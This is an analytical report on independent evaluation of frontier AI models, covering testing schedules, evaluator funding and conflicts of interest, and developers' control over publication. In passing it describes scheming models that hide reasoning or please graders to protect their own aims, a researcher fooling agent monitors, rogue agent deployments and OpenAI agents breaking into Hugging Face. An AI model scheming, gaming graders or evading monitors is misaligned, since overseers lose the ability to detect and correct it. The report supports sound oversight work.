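Any testing schedule fails if the testers have too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some new models, down from months. Later that month METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple harnesses. It expected that the model would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing.

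A short test can make a model look safer than it is, because it can miss attacks that take weeks to find, while attackers can keep looking for months after release. Suppose skilled testers need ten working days on average to find a universal jailbreak in some product, and their chance of finding it each day stays the same until they do. Their chance of finding it within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 26% for three days and 86% for 20.

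Practice since then has been mixed. In August 2025, METR had AI systems read GPT-5's reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about anything that could have made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this a big step forward. The checklist uses limited time efficiently, but it relies on the developer's own answers. Evaluators also still had little time to test. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

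In September 2026 OpenAI said it would allow outside evaluations during training, testing and deployment, with several running in parallel and some lasting weeks or months. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents among the topics they would cover. The pilots announced in November are a first attempt at this.

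The pressure comes largely from when the test happens. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that testing the final or near-final model delays the release for as long as the test lasts. Evaluators who work alongside training don't cause this delay. A developer could also release a model to a small group while adversarial testing continues, but it would have to be willing to withdraw the model if the tests went badly.

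### Is the final checkpoint too late?

Another reason to test during training, according to Apollo, is that a scheming model could pass every test of the final checkpoint if two conditions held. The model would have to be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never did anything blatant while its developer could catch it. Its reasoning would also have to be too obscure for evaluators to work out how it would act in other situations. If either condition fails, evaluators can in principle find good evidence of scheming.

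During training, a model may not yet meet both conditions. It might write openly that it is pleasing the grader to protect its own aims, and later learn to leave this out. The developer might also train the worrying text away. Each correction can be reasonable, but after enough of them the final checkpoint may write cleaner reasoning without behaving any better.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so nobody knows how best to test for one. The argument is therefore stronger for pilots than for a fixed standard.

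Testing only the final checkpoint is not enough, even if models don't scheme. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

The argument against testing early is that early checkpoints are a poor guide to the released product. Later training changes what a model refuses, and the developer may not have built the filters yet, so an attack success rate from the middle of training is almost useless to a buyer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model. Early tests can also raise false alarms. Apollo itself thinks that if a model starts deceiving users during training and later stops, the deception is less likely to be a sign of competent scheming.

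Those who favor testing the released product and those who favor testing earlier are both right, but about different claims. To show that a product withstands jailbreaks, evaluators have to test the version on sale, with its filters on, but they have to test earlier to learn what training rewarded or whether the model was safe for staff to use. Earlier tests also improve later ones, because evaluators who see a bad tendency appear halfway through training and then vanish know what to look for in the final model.

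An easy way to start is for an evaluator to send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on each checkpoint. The developer then returns the full records. Apollo thinks developers can and should do this right away. But the evaluator can't follow up on a strange answer this way, so Apollo considers direct access to the checkpoints strictly more useful.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best example so far of a periodic assessment that isn't tied to a launch. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the exercise to February and March, so the report came out about seven weeks after the exercise ended.

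According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. METR combined this with several other kinds of evidence:

- six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure;
- incidents of deception or overreach from public reports, from the companies' private disclosures and from METR's own tests;
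- information about how the companies trained their models and monitored their agents.

In the most direct test of robustness, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Because current models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks, METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool monitors this way.

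METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion could soon be out of date. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

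Looking at whole companies let METR examine monitoring and internal use, which a test of one model before launch would mostly miss. METR has moved its own work in this direction, and lists nine evaluation reports on particular models from 2025 but only two from 2026, as of late September. The change isn't cheap. In late 2025 METR said its risk assessment work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. That was a fundraising target for a whole programme, not the price of one report.

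Only four companies took part in the report, under negotiated agreements on which the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR. METR describes a hands-on test of monitoring at only one of them. The report also concerns loss of control, so a bank can't use it to judge whether a criminal could jailbreak a product it plans to buy. Much of the report relies on expert judgement, which makes editions harder to compare.

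METR spent 11 weeks between August and October on another exercise. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up research at one company, so it can't show whether monitoring at the four companies got better or worse after the spring.

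## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR did not charge the four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, and it states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has to consider who will hire it next year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers can choose among evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient.

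### When softening a report pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model. It can report the weakness plainly, or soften the report by moving the finding to an appendix and calling it an area for future work. Let q be the amount by which a plain report raises the chance of losing the developer's future contracts, L the value of those contracts, d the chance that someone exposes the softening, and P the penalty if they do. Softening pays when

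qL > dP.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a plain report raises an evaluator's chance of losing $2 million of future work by 50 percentage points. The report's expected cost to the evaluator is then $1 million. If softening the report carries a 5% chance of exposure and a $10 million penalty, its expected cost is only $500,000, so the evaluator is financially better off softening it. The two options cost the same when the chance of exposure equals the expected cost of a plain report divided by the penalty, which here is 10%.

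Small evaluators are harder to deter, because an evaluator worth $4 million can't lose $10 million. With the penalty capped at $4 million, the break-even rate rises to 25%. Softened results are also hard to detect in AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a model can answer the same input differently by chance, so a softened result can look like ordinary variation between tests. Fathom campaigns for a system of licensed evaluators, but this point doesn't depend on its proposal.

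The model does not account for evaluators' honesty, and many would refuse to soften a report at any price. But even if all of them refused, developers could still end up with lenient evaluators. If some evaluators are naturally stricter than others and developers rehire the ones whose reports they like, the lenient ones will get more and more of the work.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed nearly every term in this formula at once. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified firm to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report the results to the regulator.

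Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

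The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- the researchers randomly chose each plant's auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

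Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with an independent measurement under both systems.

Auditors under the old system made plants look cleaner than they were. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but only 41% of the repeat readings met it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings showed. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

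Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. More honest firms joining the experiment can't explain that difference, so it is strong evidence that the terms of the job changed what auditors reported.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely closed or threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where a bad report had consequences.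 An accurate report on an AI model may likewise change little if nobody is prepared to delay a release because of it.

The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few plants that polluted heavily under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

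The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some false reporting continued throughout the experiment, which lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

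In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment reduced q, the repeat readings raised d, and the bonus made inaccuracy more expensive. If a similar reform cut q from 50 points to 5 in the invented example, the expected cost of a plain report would fall to $100,000 and the break-even detection rate would fall to 1%.

### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues blame this arrangement for top ratings on securities backed by risky mortgages. The agencies may also have made honest forecasting mistakes, so the bad ratings alone don't prove that payment was the cause.

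A study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues summarise, gives more direct evidence of the cause. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The model predicts this pattern because a larger L makes softening more attractive, whereas a simple difference in methods would not obviously produce it.

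The evidence on financial auditors is less one-sided. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) claims that research on auditing shows a systematic bias towards results that managers like. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. But one case can't show how common the problem is. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies and found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from a client and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of keeping the client, which in the model means that dP exceeds qL.

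These results are compatible. An auditor whose client goes bankrupt without warning will probably face questions within a year or two, so the chance of detection is high, but it was low in Gujarat because hardly anyone checked the audits.

Penalties may also work badly against bias that evaluators don't notice in themselves, because someone who sincerely believes a lenient conclusion has no reason to fear exposure. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat auditors responded to incentives, but many of them were making up numbers, which is usually deliberate. AI evaluators are more likely to face a judgement call, such as whether three strange transcripts amount to a pattern.

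### Where the comparison with AI fails

Two competent AI laboratories may get different results from the same model, as the national institutes found when they tested the same public model, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. A repeat test that disagrees with the first is therefore weaker proof of softening for AI models than for chimneys. If a second evaluator rechecks 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, but can prove that a softened report is misleading only half the time, the detection rate is 10%, which only just reaches break-even in the invented example.

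Gujarat also had far more auditors, with 42 firms in the first year. Random assignment is less effective when only four or five organisations can do the job, because a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. But a small market also makes each evaluator's reputation more visible. Duflo and colleagues expect concentrated markets to give auditors better incentives, but say recent American history shows that concentration isn't enough without oversight.

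The largest difference is that AI evaluators often depend more on access than on money. A Gujarat auditor could lose a fee, whereas an evaluator that offends a developer may also lose the chance to see the developer's next unreleased model. Refusing payment therefore lowers L but doesn't reduce it to zero.

### What evaluators receive from developers

The FrontierMath case shows what can go wrong when an evaluator doesn't disclose its funding. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. The funding became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI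 restricted what it could disclose, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch favoured it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, an embarrassing result for its funder, although a different set-up and set of problems may explain much of the gap from OpenAI's own score. But the previous December, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's headline result without knowing that the company had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. SecureBio's rules would have helped. It shares some tasks with nobody, doesn't give developers the solutions to its other private tasks, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding.

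METR takes no money from AI developers. It relies on donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million (CNBC, 2026). The figures aren't quite comparable, because commitments may cover several years, but METR clearly doesn't need developers' fees to operate.

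It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. With $71 million, it could presumably buy much of this computing itself, so the threat of losing the tokens is probably modest. But it can't buy early access to an unreleased model.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome and doesn't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. The case for fees is practical, since an evaluation industry that relies on gifts may never grow large enough to test every important model. A flat fee removes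 the reward for a particular finding, but evaluators still have an incentive to please companies that could hire them again.

SecureBio falls in between, asking some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and taking nothing for others.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter far more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic is paying directly for the work of Faculty, which Accenture owns. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the wider relationship is worth $100 million in future profit to a consultancy. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing it by two percentage points, the expected cost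 would be $2 million, twice that of a plain report in the earlier example.

A large consultancy also has more to lose if it gets caught softening a report, because thousands of other clients rely on its word. That counts in Accenture's favour, but Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect too, and it collapsed after the Enron scandal. Anthropic seems to regard the arrangement as temporary. CNBC quotes the company as saying that the work is too urgent to wait and that, in the long term, funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

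Individual evaluators can also have financial ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some come from these companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, while others may later take jobs at companies they have tested. The prospect of a job may be the stronger influence. If an evaluator owns $1 million of shares and a bad report cuts the company's value by 1%, the evaluator loses $10,000. If the same report lowers the chance of a job offer by ten percentage points, and the job would pay $300,000 a year more than the evaluator's current one, the expected loss is $30,000 for every year in the job. These figures are also invented, but they show why it could matter that, as Bak-Coleman complains, the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard overlooks pending job offers.

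### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled levy | Developers pay but don't choose, so leniency earns no repeat business | Needs a law, and a fund that developers can't control |
| Public funding | Evaluators don't need developers' fees | Governments can cut budgets or steer the work |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators don't need developers' fees | Money is unpredictable, and donors have priorities |
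| Random assignment | A developer can't reward a lenient evaluator | Needs several qualified evaluators |
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the conflict | The conflict remains |
| Cooling-off periods | A job offer is worth less during an evaluation | May put scarce experts off evaluation work |
| AI Evaluator Forum's standard | Rules out the most serious conflicts | Voluntary, and leaves the choice of evaluator to developers |

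**Pooled levies** most closely resemble what worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay evaluators that the nonprofit chooses. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. Two companies at the top of that range would together contribute more than the $71 million METR raised.

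Their plan appears to rely on companies agreeing to contribute, so a company can still stop paying if the fund's evaluators are too harsh. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about user content, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay into a fund in advance. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators govern would assign the work, and a developer could object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the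 original evaluator could veto, similar to the unannounced readings in Gujarat. The proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from such a fund, but that doesn't weaken the case for preventing developers from choosing the evaluators they pay for.

There are only partial precedents for making AI developers fund outside evaluators they don't choose. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund oversight of auditors, and the companies still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the companies can't take their applications to a more lenient agency, but the reviewer is a regulator rather than an outside evaluator. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can appoint an outside expert to review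 a financial firm and make the firm pay. But it uses this power case by case, so this example doesn't show whether a levy could support regular tests of every leading model.

Random assignment could start on a small scale without a levy. Developers could agree on a list of qualified evaluators and let an outside body draw one for each major release. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's tools and records. A two-year assignment would give an evaluator that time and prevent the developer from replacing it after one bad report.

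Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period. Rotation limits friendships and dependence, but it does little if the developer picks the next evaluator. The three-year limit in Gujarat didn't stop auditors from reporting what plant owners wanted.

Cooling-off periods are harder to apply to people than to organisations. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally voids contracts that stop employees from taking a new job. American accounting law restricts the accounting firm instead. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief within a year, the firm can't audit that company. An equivalent rule for AI would make an evaluation organisation stop evaluating a developer for a year after the developer hired the organisation's lead evaluator. The evaluator could still change jobs, but a developer could abuse the rule to get rid of a team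 it disliked by hiring the team's leader.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires much less than Gujarat's reform and allows a developer to choose and pay its evaluator. As SecureBio, a Forum member, applies the standard, an evaluator must not accept funding that depends on its results or let a developer control its work through money or management, and it must disclose other conflicts. The evaluator keeps control over its methods and the analysis in its own reports. The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter because it also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with a leading AI company, as Accenture does.

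Forum members helped write the rules and compete with consultancies for evaluation work, so they have some interest in excluding Accenture. The rule is still sensible, because a consultancy's other business can be much larger than its evaluation fee.

### Donors and scarce experts

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding. METR writes that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and its donors presumably share that concern. Relying on such donors might tempt an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, while relying on developers might tempt it to play the danger down. A single source can also provide a large share of an evaluator's funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several philanthropists, secured about $17 million for METR in 2024. That is more than the total contributions METR received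 that year, so the money probably arrived in stages.

There is little sign that donors have distorted METR's results. Its review of Anthropic's July models agreed with the company that catastrophic risks were low, which would have disappointed a donor hoping for alarming findings. Donors' influence on the choice of subject is easier to see. METR studies loss of control, and a shop can't learn from its work whether its AI assistant leaks addresses. Kalkar and colleagues complain more generally that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks at the expense of everyday ones.

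An evaluator can reduce this pressure by taking money from funders with different interests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. If one side dislikes a finding, the other has a reason to defend it. Separate committees oversee the institute's research and review the results. An AI equivalent could combine a levy on developers with public money and a smaller share from donors.

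The other objection is that strict rules would leave too few people to do the work. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. People who have trained leading models know where to look for problems, but they often still own shares in their former employer. Banning anyone with past ties would produce independent evaluators who didn't know what to ask.

Apollo's approach is more practical because it removes the person with the conflict from one evaluation and lets the rest of the organisation continue. That person can still explain how training works, or evaluate a developer in which they have no stake, though they may have an interest in making a competitor look bad. The approach is harder to apply in a team of six, where losing the only specialist may end the project.

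The rules could also depend on how the result will be used. For a small study that other researchers can repeat with an ordinary account, disclosure is probably enough. Outsiders can't repeat a confidential assessment that a developer will use to justify releasing a dangerous model, so the developer should not choose the evaluator, and nobody on the evaluation team should own shares in the developer. If these rules leave too few qualified people, a second team with different ties can check the first team's work. That costs more, but it doesn't require anyone to be free of every conflict of interest.

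## Who controls what is published

Even METR, which takes no money from AI developers, needed OpenAI's approval in October 2025 to publish a review of the company's work. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR reviewed the method. METR (2025) discloses that a non-disclosure agreement required it to give OpenAI the post "for review and approval". OpenAI had also set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher conclusion.

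### From discovery to publication

Suppose a contracted evaluator finds that a shop's AI assistant reveals a customer's address in 9 of 200 attempts. This result can be dropped at any of five steps before a customer reads it.

The evaluator usually tells the developer about a finding first, and the developer may spot a mistake in the test or supply missing evidence. When the investigators of the Hugging Face attack told OpenAI about gaps in their data, they got a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. But a developer can also insist that the test was faulty and ask for more runs. If the contract ends before they resolve the dispute, the evaluator may drop the finding.

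The developer then gets time to fix the flaw. In software security this disclosure period is often 90 days, and the 2024 safe-harbour proposal for AI researchers suggested the same. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets the deadline itself, so a slow company can't delay publication indefinitely. If a contract has no deadline, the developer can keep asking for more time until nobody uses the product anymore. Even 90 days is long, because the leading model changes about every seven weeks.

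An evaluator may also be unable to check whether the developer has fixed the flaws it found. METR and Redwood Research finished a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents on 11 August 2026 and published a summary ten weeks later, on 22 October. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times.

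Next, the developer's staff check the draft for confidential information. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish such information without the company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" to include everything the evaluator learned through its special access, the evaluator needs consent to publish the 9 in 200 figure too.

A developer can redact part of a result. For example, it might remove the rate and the number of attempts from the shop's report but leave the statement that the assistant "sometimes" reveals addresses. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own.

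Even an evaluator that controls the wording and release date of its report may soften it to protect its future access. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, and that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell how much it changed the report.

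Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwelcome finding has a 90% chance of passing each of the five steps, while a welcome one always passes. Then only 59% of unwelcome findings (0.9^5) are published. If evaluators find equal numbers of both kinds, about 63% of published findings will be favourable, even if nobody lied.

### Secrets and embarrassment

Developers have good reasons to withhold working attacks, personal data and trade secrets such as training methods. The evaluator can usually remove these details and still publish the result. The shop's customers need to know that a particular wording gets an address out of the assistant 9 times in 200, but they don't need the wording itself.

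A developer that withholds a detail it would have published if the result were good is probably just avoiding embarrassment. For example, a developer that publishes its low attack success rates can't reasonably claim that a high one is a trade secret. This rule is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see both the good results and the bad ones.

The reasons can overlap, as they did with METR's November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could also give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster,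 which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

Both reasons are plausible, but they would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made them for safety alone. The company was also preparing for a stock market listing that month, which gave it more reason than usual to protect its secrets and its image. Despite the redactions, METR could publish its headline estimate of the acceleration and say publicly that the company's August risk report had understated it.

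The public lost the means to check these conclusions. METR said that people must now rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be. The roadmap argument is weaker for those estimates, because knowing how much faster a rival is moving doesn't by itself show anyone how to do the same.

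### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. According to one of the people, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

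Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

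The story relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since a right to approve reports is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's reply is also hard to reconcile with the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently. Both groups expect more transparency in future evaluations.

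A week later Anthropic announced three levels of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the two higher levels don't need approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public without revealing what was removed. METR is at the highest level, where Anthropic says it can't veto findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. SecureBio started at the lowest level, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

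New evaluators may well make more mistakes or be careless with secrets, so Anthropic can reasonably check their drafts. But it could correct errors and remove secrets without a right to block the whole report. New evaluators also have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, because it decides whether to give them more access and freedom later. McCandlish said the work on METR's November report began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so that report does not test the new terms.

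### OpenAI's terms for Apollo

OpenAI's November agreements cover limited pilots, and the published terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Apollo will write two reports. The first will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, and the second will cover tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of what it may publish.

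OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't provide for an outside arbiter, so if the two sides disagree about whether something is confidential, Apollo's main protection appears to be its right to explain the effect of the redaction.

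A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call attestation, or if Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff ignored an alarm all weekend. If Apollo can verify this in the logs, it can report it. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

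Attestation keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of a report. But it also lets a developer keep out true testimony that left no written trace, which is often the reason to interview someone. Attestation could also expose the source. If only three approved engineers were on duty that weekend, asking OpenAI to confirm the story narrows the possible sources to those three.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
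|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, 2025 review | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | They agreed to publish only a broad summary | Not on their own |
| Anthropic, lowest level | Anthropic has to approve | Not reported |
| Anthropic, two higher levels | The evaluator | Yes, and it can challenge them |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Apollo, subject to redactions and attestation | Yes, and it can explain their effect |

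### The right to say what is missing

Apollo's reports will also list questions it could not assess. Apollo needs this right because no developer will ever publish everything, and without it readers can't tell why a report omits a topic. If a report doesn't mention how staff respond to alarms, the evaluators may have found no problem, never looked, or found something that the developer removed. If Apollo states that it asked for the alarm records and didn't get them, readers will know that Apollo didn't leave the topic out because it found no problem.

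The right to report limitations also puts some pressure on the developer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers know a seller has information it could prove at no cost, they will treat silence as bad news. Sellers with anything better than the worst news then have a reason to disclose it. This works only if buyers know that the information exists, which they can learn from the reported limitations.

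The pressure to disclose is much weaker when the developer has a good reason to stay silent. If OpenAI withholds a training record that would help its rivals, readers can't conclude that the record looks bad, because OpenAI would withhold a good one too. A list of limitations can't replace the missing evidence either. A bank that learns Apollo couldn't examine the alarm records still doesn't know whether anyone responds to alarms. Apollo can also list only the gaps it knows about, which is a serious problem when the developer chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

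### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, reported in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

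Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. But he says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

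The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside researcher. According to Balesni, the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. They asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on the private messaging app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

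Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says the access was a mistake and that she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

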